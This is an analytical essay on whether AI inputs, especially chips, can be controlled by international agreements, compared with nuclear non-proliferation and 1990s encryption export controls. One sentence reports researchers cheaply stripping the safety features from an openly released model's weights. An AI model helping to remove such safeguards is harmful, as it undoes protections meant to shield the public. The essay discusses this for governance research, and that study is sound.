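# Excludability of AI Technology and the Limits of Control-Based International Agreements

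## What excludability means and why a control agreement needs it

Excludability is the degree to which those who hold a good can keep others from using it. The term comes from the economics of public goods. Many international agreements on dangerous technologies are control-based, meaning that their members try to reduce a danger by restricting who may obtain or use the technology or its inputs. Such an agreement restrains only those who join and comply. Everyone else is a non-participant, including states that refuse to sign, signatories that cheat, and companies or people beyond the reach of the signatories' law. The agreement protects against non-participants only to the extent that its members can keep the technology from them. Researchers disagree about how far this is possible for artificial intelligence (AI), and much of the disagreement concerns computer chips.

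### Excludability and rivalry

Economists sort goods by excludability and by rivalry, which means that one person's use of a good leaves less of it for others. In 1954, Paul Samuelson defined a "collective consumption good" using only rivalry, as a good that each person can consume without leaving less for anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* dates Richard Musgrave's criterion of excludability to 1959, and Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, finds that Musgrave was also the first to combine both criteria in one definition, in 1969.

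A bag of rice is a private good because the shopkeeper can refuse to hand it over and nobody can eat rice that someone else has eaten. A film in a cinema is a club good. The cinema can turn people away, but an extra viewer in a half-empty hall takes nothing from the others. National defence is a public good, since an army that defends a country defends every resident, including those who pay no tax. Fish in the open sea are an example of the fourth combination, because they are rivalrous but it is hard to keep people from catching them.

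Goods can move between these categories. Anyone with a receiver could once listen to a radio broadcast, but digital technology now lets broadcasters exclude listeners. Cars are excludable partly because locks are cheap and partly because governments prosecute theft. Excludability therefore depends on law and the cost of enforcement as well as on physics. The legal part is weak between states, because no police force has authority over them. AI also includes both ideas and physical objects, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies differently: the idea of a steam engine is a public good, while any particular steam engine is a private one.

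### The parts of AI

To make a modern AI model, a developer runs a learning procedure over a large body of data on many specialised chips. The result is a file of weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. Whoever has the file and enough chips can run the model. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, graded the inputs and the finished model on several properties that bear on control, including these two:

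| Part of AI | What it is | Excludability | Concentration of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Computing power, supplied mainly by specialised chips | High | High |
| Data | The text, images and other material used in training | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | The code and methods that define the model and its training | Low | Medium |
| Talent | People with the necessary expertise | Medium | Medium |
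| Trained model | The weights | Medium | High |

The grades are judgements, but the reasoning for the high grade is simple. Anyone who wants to run a computation on an AI chip must either possess the chip or rent time on it from a company that does. Whoever possesses the chip can refuse access, as a last resort by cutting the power or the network connection. A hacker may steal time on a chip, but the owner can expel the intruder after noticing. Chips are also rivalrous, because each performs only so many operations a second and two users cannot use the same capacity at once.

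A published algorithm has neither property. Once a paper or code is on the web, readers can copy it at almost no cost, and the copies survive even if the original host deletes the file. Sastry and colleagues call this the "copy problem", an existing term. A company can keep data and algorithms private before publication. Afterwards it can rely on intellectual property rights, contracts and criminal law, but these are weaker across borders, and they may burden law-abiding users while foreign or criminal users ignore them. Governments can restrict the movement of talent by refusing visas or attract it by granting them, but civil liberties limit how much further they can go.

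The medium excludability grade for trained models covers two very different conditions. While a developer keeps the weights on its own machines, outsiders can access the model only on the developer's terms, unless they steal the weights. Once the weights are released or stolen, they can be copied like any other file.

### The argument that AI has no excludable input

Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), turned the concept against proposals for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material and assists peaceful nuclear uses. Their argument has this form:

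1. The nuclear non-proliferation regime is essentially a supplier cartel, a group of states that controls an input others need and supplies it only on conditions. Countries that want nuclear energy get the material; countries bent on weapons do not.
2. A supplier cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them.
3. AI has no such input, no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium.
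4. A regime for AI on the nuclear pattern is therefore unlikely to succeed.

Nearly all the controversy is about the third premise. Horowitz and Kahn consider chips the closest candidate and grant that few firms supply them. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates manufacturing of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, while the American company Nvidia dominates chip design. But Horowitz and Kahn think this concentration is not enough. Smugglers already get advanced chips into China. Chinese companies have strong economic reasons to catch up and may eventually succeed, and slightly less advanced know-how is already spreading. Better algorithms also raise performance without better chips, and companies that sell AI have a commercial interest in making their models widely available. If freely available models a little behind the best ones suffice for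 most business, criminal and military purposes, states have much less reason to amass controlled chips.

These reasons differ in strength. Smuggling by itself is weak evidence, because nuclear controls leak too. Sastry and colleagues note that North Korea built up its nuclear capacity partly through illicit networks, yet they still credit nuclear controls with keeping proliferation low. Smuggling matters only if enough gets through to serve its purpose. The ease of copying knowledge is also less distinctive than it seems, because information about bomb design can spread too, and historical research suggests that this information is often not enough to build a weapon.

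The point about finished models is much harder to answer, and Sastry and colleagues, who favour control of compute, concede it. They find no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of a model's weights, which lets someone with moderate expertise bypass the large compute requirements of training. A weights file is already the product of that training, whereas someone with a bomb blueprint still needs fissile material.

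Horowitz and Kahn name two further differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI is a general-purpose technology with uses in every sector, while the most important geopolitical use of nuclear fission is in weapons. AI's strategic value also rises gradually with performance. A state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even a crude one transforms its position.

The objection from generality is common. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American security think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap, though it also describes the rivalry over AI as a competition for inputs such as compute and chip factories. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports that critics also stress that digital technology is hard to detect and that non-state actors play a large part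 in AI research. Hatz still finds the nuclear comparison useful, partly because it is informative to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

### The reply that chips are excludable

Defenders of control use the same concept of excludability as Horowitz and Kahn and largely share their picture of how a cartel works, but disagree with them about chips. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued that a nuclear bomb and a large AI model both require finite physical inputs that few actors have.

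*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2025, dated September 2024) argues that chips may be even easier to control than nuclear goods. The goods with both civil and nuclear uses that are overseen by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a cartel would need the active participation of only a small group. Belfield adds that chips are hard to stockpile, because new generations replace old ones so fast that a buyer cut off from fresh supplies soon cannot compete at the frontier, the level of the most capable models at the time.

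The obsolescence of chips offers less protection than it first appears to. Old chips lose value in a race for the frontier, but they keep working, and their owner can do more with them as algorithms improve. A stockpile that is useless for overtaking the leaders may still be enough to reach the level they had reached a few years earlier, so obsolescence offers no protection if that level is already dangerous.

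Belfield acknowledges that his proposals lose much of their appeal if more compute stops yielding better models, if algorithms improve significantly, or if developers learn to spread training over many sites. He also writes that control would encourage smuggling, research into methods that need less compute, and efforts to build independent chip industries. He judged in 2024 that smuggling was relatively small and that independence was years if not decades away. Horowitz and Kahn list nearly the same pressures but expect them to defeat control, so the two sides disagree mainly about how fast control would erode.

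### Exclusion for how long, from what, and of whom

Few people on either side of the debate argue that exclusion can be permanent. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls give the controlling country "a window of time" before competitors catch up. Sastry and colleagues expect progress in hardware and software to erode many compute controls, and suggest that such controls may affect who obtains a capability, and when, more than whether people ever obtain it.

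If algorithms keep improving, limiting a group's compute only delays its access to a capability. Suppose that controls hold the group to 1/R of the compute that the leaders used to reach the capability, and that better algorithms divide the compute needed by k every year. The group then reaches it after log R / log k years. With R = 100, the delay is between six and seven years if the requirement halves yearly, and two years if it falls tenfold yearly. These numbers are only illustrative, and smuggled chips or domestic production would shorten the delay. The value of the controls depends on what the agreement's members do during the delay. Sastry and colleagues propose that they build defences against the capabilities that are about to spread, while Horowitz and Kahn mention extending a technological lead or capturing market share.

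Preventing others from building a model is a different task from preventing them from using one. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, and Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that renting enough compute for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost at least $100 million. Running a single copy of a finished model takes relatively little compute. Altering one can also be cheap. They cite researchers who used $200 and one chip to strip the safety features from Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had made public.

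Compute controls therefore restrict those who build AI models. Sastry and colleagues estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so governments could restrict them without affecting ordinary computing. For the same reason, the restriction would not stop someone from running a small downloaded model on ordinary hardware.

Members of an agreement have more leverage over uses of AI that require more resources. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), under most plausible regimes, anyone trying to automate forbidden AI research would need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a sufficiently capable model, so denying either would be enough to prevent it. The paper therefore proposes extending non-proliferation, which in AI usually means controlling chips, to secret algorithms and training data.

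The difficulty of exclusion also depends on whether the non-participant is a state or a private actor. Cost alone keeps most private groups from building frontier models; Belfield wrote that no academic group, open-source group or start-up could raise the investment that future training runs would require. A rich state can raise it and may in time develop its own chip industry, so the supplier cartel matters most for excluding states. Private actors may be the larger problem when it comes to using finished models, because the people who can run a copy far outnumber the governments that can train a frontier model. Criminal groups that steal a model are also difficult to monitor and less sensitive to legal penalties.

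### Why a few non-participants can defeat an agreement

Agreements often do some good even when not everyone joins. If most of the factories around a city cut their smoke, the air improves even though a few refuse. An agreement against catastrophic harm from AI may not work this way, because the harm would not stay with whoever caused it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) treats the important risks of AI development as falling on all of humanity, including states that develop no AI. If a single badly controlled system could do damage everywhere, one reckless state with the means to build it could cause that damage even if a hundred others held back.

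Outsiders also have a reason to stay outside, because the safety that others' restraint produces is a public good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with two people who each value a radio station at 100 when it costs 150 to build. If they share the cost, each gains 25. If one pays alone, the payer loses 50 and the other gains 100. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so nobody builds the station although both would prefer to have it. States considering burdensome restraint on AI face a similar temptation if each would like the others to hold back for its benefit.

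Members of an agreement can reserve an excludable input for states that comply, which gives states a reason to do so. Belfield's scheme would let states import large quantities of advanced chips only if they met agreed safeguards. He expects members to enforce this out of self-interest, because a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven, would undercut their security and their economies. The threat of losing access to chips works only while the would-be haven cannot get them elsewhere.

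Finke considers a scenario in which the NATO states and China cap the compute used in training, a weaker state stays out, and the signatories cannot reliably prevent or predict the growth of its computing power. The outsider then acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap, which puts it roughly level with the leading signatories. Since the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took about four months, Finke recommends that signatories be able to withdraw at four months' notice, in time to stay ahead. He also thinks that an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories might count as a fundamental change of circumstances, which treaty law accepts under narrow conditions as grounds for leaving. The outsider could end the agreement without harming anyone, simply by coming close enough to the leaders that they no longer felt safe keeping to the cap.

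## How control of uranium and plutonium supports the nuclear regime

A nuclear bomb needs a chain reaction so fast that many atoms split before the explosion scatters them. Natural uranium cannot sustain one because only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, which splits readily, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons. A bomb-maker therefore needs uranium with a far higher share of uranium-235, or plutonium, which barely exists in nature. Producing either takes a large industrial plant, and the nuclear regime works by controlling these plants, their equipment and their output.

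### How states make bomb material

Enrichment plants turn uranium into a gas and feed it through centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that push the slightly heavier uranium-238 towards the wall. One centrifuge changes the mixture very little, so engineers link hundreds or thousands of them. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3% to 5%. The IAEA classes uranium at 20% or more as highly enriched, and weapon designers prefer about 90%.

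Plutonium comes from reactors, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel captures neutrons and turns into plutonium within days. The operator must then dissolve the used fuel, which is dangerously radioactive, and extract the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing.

The border between civil and military enrichment is less clear than the percentages suggest. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. If a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and T kilograms of waste, with uranium-235 fractions f, p and t, the work is

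W = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

Making ordinary reactor fuel takes about two thirds of the work needed to enrich uranium to 90%. Producing 28 kg of 90% uranium, which contains about 25 kg of uranium-235, takes about 5,400 separative work units from natural uranium, 1,800 from 4% reactor fuel and 500 from 20% uranium, if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. A plant that performs 5,000 units a year would need 13 months starting from natural uranium, a little over four months from reactor fuel, or about five weeks from 20% uranium.

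Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and military use, because a power programme can do without bomb-grade enrichment and reprocessing, whereas AI has no separate mode for harmful use. The contrast with AI is fair, but the nuclear lines are less sharp than the paper suggests. A state with a civil enrichment plant already has the machines it needs to make bomb-grade uranium, and France reprocesses fuel for civil use. Sastry and colleagues note that non-proliferation policy concentrates on enrichment capacity because it largely determines "breakout time", the minimum time a state needs to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon.

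### Counting the material

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, gives the values in use:

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 (an isotope made from thorium) | 8 kg |
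| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of contained uranium-235 |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of contained uranium-235 |

These figures allow for losses in manufacture, and Moore warns against reading them as the minimum needed for a bomb. The plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg, and the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg for plutonium. The figures affect how many inspections are needed, because inspectors must visit often enough that nobody can divert a significant quantity between visits. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium figure would require about twice as many inspections, which makes any revision a political fight over the budget of an underfunded agency.

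Between visits, the operator keeps accounts much as a warehouse does. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes the basic document, an itemised list of all nuclear material in an area by type, quantity, location and form. Inspectors compare the lists with their own measurements and calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

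The result is rarely zero, even when a plant has diverted nothing, because measurement is imperfect. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, instruments that leave the material intact have an uncertainty of 1 to 10%, while laboratory analysis of samples typically has an uncertainty of 0.1 to 1%. At a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a constant error of 0.1% would hide 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. The IAEA therefore also uses cameras and tamper-evident seals, which give some assurance that material has stayed on its expected route.

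A larger weakness of accounting is that it starts from what the state declares. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret enrichment programme while its declared material passed inspection. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary describes the reforms that followed such discoveries. From 1993 the agency worked on checking that declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 it adopted the Model Additional Protocol, which requires states that accept it to supply more information and give inspectors wider access. Analysts now compare states' reports with inspection data, satellite and trade information, and open sources. Even so, an IAEA (2014) document still places accounting for material and verifying it in the field at the core of the system.

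The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates export controls on the equipment a state would need for a secret plant. Its 48 member governments agree on lists of nuclear goods and of ordinary industrial goods with nuclear uses, and each member licenses exports under its own law. The group has no treaty and no inspectors. Its controls make a hidden plant slower and more expensive to build, which gives inspectors and intelligence agencies more time to find it. Inspections also let exporters sell reactors and fuel with less fear that the buyer will use them to make weapons.

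### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, gives states a reason to accept these controls. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and to place all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits other parties to help them with it. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons but promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

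Nearly every state has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and the IAEA inspects only particular items and facilities there. The five recognised nuclear powers let the IAEA inspect facilities that they volunteer. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) treat help with nuclear energy as a main incentive to take part.

The bargain can bring a state closer to a bomb, because civil assistance trains engineers and may leave the state with reactors or enrichment plants. The treaty also lets a member withdraw on three months' notice, so a state can in principle build up its capacity as a member and then leave.

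Hatz reports the view of Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers that wrote it were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. An earlier American proposal for international control, the Baruch Plan, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance.

### Knowledge leaked while material stayed scarce

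In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California began testing whether a country without access to secrets could design a nuclear bomb. It gave the task to two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and barred them from classified information. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, has published declassified records of this "Nth Country Experiment".

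The physicists chose an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. They could have finished a simpler uranium design much sooner but found implosion more challenging and more promising. By the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work, they had a design detailed enough for a machine shop to make. Livermore did not build it, but James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the one at Hiroshima.

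According to the same records, the imagined country would still have needed 50 kg of plutonium. To produce it, the country would have had to spend about $60 million on a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants, then about $10 million a year on fuel and several hundred staff. Plutonium was the major expense of the weapon. The design also required more skill than every group of three physicists would have. Frank placed these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and stressed that people pass on much weapons skill through practice. The experiment is good evidence that secrecy about design gives weak protection, but it did not test whether a poor country could manufacture the bomb.

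Scarce material delayed the Soviet bomb even after espionage had revealed the American design. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, after it had found uranium, built a reactor and separated the plutonium. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord sees the episode as a warning for AI, because even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. His conclusion applies most strongly to rivals that already have the chips.

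Abdul Qadeer Khan's theft was more damaging because it concerned how to produce the material itself. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company, and left with centrifuge designs and the names of firms that made the parts. After helping Pakistan build its enrichment programme, he ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya also received a bomb design, but it had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. Designs and parts were not enough without engineers to assemble and run thousands of delicate machines.

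### India, Pakistan and North Korea

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today, and nobody has carried out a nuclear terrorist attack, as Sastry and colleagues point out. It is unclear how much the regime contributed to this, because American security guarantees also gave allies such as Germany and Japan less reason to build bombs.

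Exclusion failed when India first tested a nuclear device in 1974. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States, in return for a promise of peaceful use. India said its "peaceful nuclear explosion" kept that promise. It had not joined the NPT and the reactor was not under IAEA safeguards, so inspectors could not enforce the promise. Exporting states set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response. In 2008 the group exempted India from its rule against selling to states that keep some nuclear facilities outside safeguards, because the United States and others wanted trade and a partnership with India.

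Exclusion worked against Pakistan's plutonium route to a bomb but failed against its uranium route. France had agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant but backed out in 1978 under American pressure. By then Khan was working on centrifuges, and Pakistan was buying components from European firms, often parts that were not yet on any export list. Enforcement also weakened when the United States, which had cut off aid in 1979 over the enrichment programme, restored it in 1981 because it wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998.

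The nuclear regime failed to stop North Korea mainly because enforcement failed. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. Material accounting worked when inspectors arrived in 1992, as their measurements indicated that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused further access, froze its plutonium production under a deal with the United States in 1994, and announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 after the deal collapsed. It tested a bomb in 2006. Outside powers never found a penalty that they were willing to impose and that North Korea feared enough to stop. Exclusion was weak too, since North Korea needed foreign suppliers much less than a country that wanted a modern power industry would. It had its own uranium ore and built its reactor to an old British design that was publicly available.

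### What inspectors cannot do

The IAEA cannot punish violations itself, but its board of 35 states can report them to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions or authorise force. In the Lawfare article *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, Wasil (2024) describes what happened after violations in three countries.

An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors confirmed violations, the Security Council imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran agreed to limit its programme and accept extensive inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran kept complying at first, as IAEA reports confirmed, and then gradually stopped. Inspection had worked, but the agreement also needed the United States to keep its commitments. By that time Iran had its own centrifuge industry, so denying it equipment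 would have had little effect, and the remaining controls were inspection, pressure and force. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

Wasil's other two cases concern chemical weapons and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose founders modelled it on the IAEA. The OPCW has stronger formal rights than the IAEA, including inspections at 12 hours' notice. In 2021 it suspended some of Syria's privileges for breaking the chemical weapons treaty, but Russia's support for Syria blocked tougher measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia faced American sanctions, but Wasil reports no official OPCW investigation. Good detection does not help much when the violator is a great power or is protected by one. This is a serious limitation for AI agreements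 because the states most able to break one are the United States and China.

### Comparing uranium with chips

In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare AI training with uranium enrichment. They liken the factories that make chips for training models to the mining and milling that produce uranium for centrifuges to enrich. In both cases, a slow, costly and visible process depends on an input that governments can regulate. The match is inexact, and they point out that a chip is closer to a centrifuge than to uranium, since it does the processing. On that comparison, a data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant, and data to the uranium.

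A smuggled centrifuge or chip keeps producing for years, whereas uranium is consumed in use. Controls on centrifuge parts, which A. Q. Khan evaded, are therefore a better precedent for chip controls than controls on uranium.

Chips are also harder to detect than uranium and plutonium, because they emit no distinctive radiation that inspectors could identify or border guards could scan for. But they are easier to count, since they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, and counting them avoids the measurement error that comes with plutonium dissolved in a tank. Krawec, who matched 24 IAEA tools to possible AI counterparts, still rated a compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware as having low feasibility, chiefly because no international body has the authority to demand one. Even a complete inventory would reveal little about how the chips were used, such as which model they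 trained. In nuclear inspections, by contrast, a trace of highly enriched uranium on a swab can expose a false declaration.

The nuclear threshold is also more stable than an AI threshold would be. The IAEA still uses the significant quantities for uranium that it first published in 1980, because the physics of a bomb does not change. The compute needed for a given AI capability falls as algorithms improve, so an AI agency would have to keep lowering its threshold. By Moore's reasoning about plutonium, each reduction would mean more inspection.

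The strongest point in favour of chips is that many steps in making them have far fewer manufacturers than the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees. But the count Belfield uses for this comparison covers goods with both civil and nuclear uses, and leaves out producers of enriched uranium and plutonium.

We cannot tell from the number of current manufacturers how long an outsider would need to become one. An industry may have a single supplier because nobody else can do the work, or because customers have been content to buy from the best firm. An embargo removes the second reason, because it gives producers in the embargoed country a guaranteed market and their government a motive to fund them. In 1945 only the United States could make bomb material, a higher concentration than in any part of the chip industry, and its monopoly on the bomb lasted four years. Pakistan lost the reprocessing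 plant it had ordered from France but produced bomb material with centrifuges instead.

The historical cases do not show that chips will follow the same course. Khan copied 1970s centrifuges, and a state needs only enough of them to pass a fixed threshold once. A competitive chip industry must make billions of tiny features on each chip with few defects, and keep up with rivals who improve every year. But a state that wants only to reach a fixed AI capability some years late can manage with worse chips and more electricity. The useful measure is therefore how much time and money an outsider would need to get a substitute good enough for its purpose. The number of current suppliers is only a rough guide to this.

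Hatz's review of 43 works gives a reason to make the comparison despite these mismatches. Her main finding is that researchers often use the nuclear case in ways that do not depend on close similarity, such as borrowing concepts like deterrence, learning from failures, or getting ambitious proposals considered. She also repeats a caution from the works that there has been only one nuclear history, so nobody can compare it with a history without the regime to see what difference the regime made.

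Sastry and colleagues cite the observation that nuclear rules grew out of decades of crises. Nuclear exporters formed their group after India's nuclear test, and the IAEA widened its inspections after Iraq deceived it. These changes were still useful because most of the world's bomb material remained under guard after each failure. By contrast, if a developer releases the weights of a dangerous AI model, later rules cannot recover the copies, so Sastry and colleagues want controls in place before that happens.

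## How export controls on encryption software gave way

Nuclear controls survived the leak of bomb designs because the material stayed scarce. Encryption software needs no scarce material, yet the United States and its allies tried for decades to control it. An encryption algorithm scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a number the user keeps secret, can read it. American intelligence agencies had an interest in keeping strong encryption rare so that they could go on reading foreign communications.

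### The attempt to control research

Until the 1970s, little research on cryptography took place outside the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. In 1977 three researchers at MIT devised RSA, a practical system of this kind. That same year the US government published the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an algorithm for protecting its unclassified data.

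Export law covered technical information as well as equipment, and a talk at an open meeting could count as an export if foreigners might learn from it. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), an NSA employee unofficially warned the organisers of an engineering conference that a presentation by Hellman's group could break this law. The researchers consulted Stanford's lawyers and went ahead. MIT held back the copies of the RSA report that *Scientific American* readers had requested, then posted them after taking legal advice. The NSA also had a secrecy order placed on a Wisconsin professor's patent application, but the order was later lifted.

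The NSA hoped for powers over cryptography research like those over nuclear weapons research, which American law treats as secret from the moment of its creation. A committee of university representatives and others offered only a voluntary scheme, in which authors could send papers to the agency before publication. The scheme began in 1980, and the agency asked for few changes. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, call the attempt to control research a dramatic failure. Diffie was a party to these disputes, but the National Research Council's account is similar. Both accounts also say that the government could still control the sale of finished products.

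### Munitions and the 40-bit limit

The United States classed encryption products as munitions. An exporter generally needed a State Department licence that named the customer, and approval could take weeks or months. This process suited cipher machines sold to foreign ministries, but not software sold through chains of resellers who might not know the buyers.

In 1992 the software industry and the government agreed on faster approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. If an algorithm has no flaws, an eavesdropper has to try the possible keys one by one. A key of n bits has 2<sup>n</sup> possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) found no analytical basis for the 40-bit figure and described it as probably a political compromise.

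The 40-bit limit soon looked weak. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, recovered a 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. In January 1996 an MIT student recovered one with a single $83,000 machine that tested 830,000 keys a second. At that rate, trying every 40-bit key would take 15 days, and trying every 56-bit key about 2,700 years. Diffie and Landau point out that even 40-bit encryption could hamper bulk surveillance, because interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to identify a message as worth recording.

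Longer keys make encryption much harder for an eavesdropper to break while adding almost no burden for the user. Customers therefore had no reason to accept a merely adequate key, and by the late 1990s many wanted 128-bit keys.

### PGP and the Bernstein case

In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies spread over the Internet and abroad. A federal grand jury investigated whether Zimmermann had broken export law, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without explanation.

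By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the text that programmers write and read, as a book. It used a typeface that made the code easy to scan back into a computer file. The government did not contest that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected the book, and Diffie and Landau suspect that this helped end the investigation. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the program. The government was treating the same text as a publication on paper but as a controlled export on disk.

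Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged these rules in court. In 1992 he had asked the State Department about publishing his encryption program, Snuffle, and officials had told him he needed a licence. A district court ruled in his favour in 1997 but suspended its order during the government's appeal. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the decision two to one, finding that the rules "operate as a prepublication licensing scheme". The website Internet Library reports that one of the two judges in the majority saw merit in the dissenter's view that source code is often not expressive speech, and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

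The ruling set no lasting precedent. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the court withdrew it to rehear the case, and that the government changed its regulations before the rehearing. The case went back to the district court and ended in 2003. The litigation put pressure on the government, but no final judgment struck down the controls.

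### COCOM and the Wassenaar Arrangement

During the Cold War, the United States coordinated its export controls, including those on encryption, with most of Western Europe, Japan and Australia through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). In 1991, the year of PGP's release, COCOM decided to allow exports of mass-market and public-domain encryption software. Most members followed the decision, but the United States kept its own rules (Koops, 2005, *Crypto Law Survey*). American companies therefore faced restrictions that many competitors in allied countries did not.

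COCOM dissolved in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia and other former adversaries. Members agree on a common list of controlled goods, but each decides on licences under its own law. Wassenaar kept COCOM's exemption for widely available software, known as the General Software Note. Denmark had no encryption controls, while Australia, New Zealand and the United States controlled software that the note would have exempted.

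In December 1998 the United States persuaded the other members to narrow the exemption. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Wassenaar Arrangement 1998* reprints the new text, whose main rules for ordinary secret-key encryption were these:

| Product | Treatment under the common list |
|---|---|
| Public-domain software | Free of control at any key length |
| Mass-market products that users cannot easily alter | Free of control up to 64 bits |
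| Most other encryption products | Free of control up to 56 bits |
| Equipment limited to banking or money transactions | Free of control |

The U.S. and German governments described the Wassenaar deal in opposite ways. In the U.S. Commerce Department's *U.S. Applauds Agreement on Encryption in International Export Control* (1998), the American envoy praised it for "leveling the playing field for exporters". A German ministry announced, in a press release translated in *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar*, that members had relaxed the controls and refused to require "key recovery", a way for governments to obtain users' keys. Both accounts had some basis, because the deal freed many weaker products from controls but restricted strong mass-market software that many members had previously allowed to be exported.

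The exemption for public-domain software left a large gap in the export controls. It covered any software "made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination", even if the author kept the copyright. The free version of PGP apparently qualified. A 128-bit program sold in shops did not, so the rules restricted businesses that sold strong encryption more than programmers who gave it away.

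### Foreign suppliers and free copies

Foreign buyers who could not get a strong American encryption product could try another country's. Digital Data Security Limited, a New Zealand company that sold encryption software, cited a count of 1,601 encryption products in September 1997, of which 653 came from 472 companies outside the United States. The supplier countries included several members of Wassenaar, as well as Israel, which was not a member.

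The count exaggerates how easily buyers could replace American products. The National Research Council examined brochures and manuals for foreign products and found serious faults, such as a British program that accepted a one-character key. Most foreign products were also separate security tools, while American companies led in the browsers, operating systems and office programs that people already used. But American encryption was not reliably better. A magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography got into protected files from four of eight popular American programs in under two hours.

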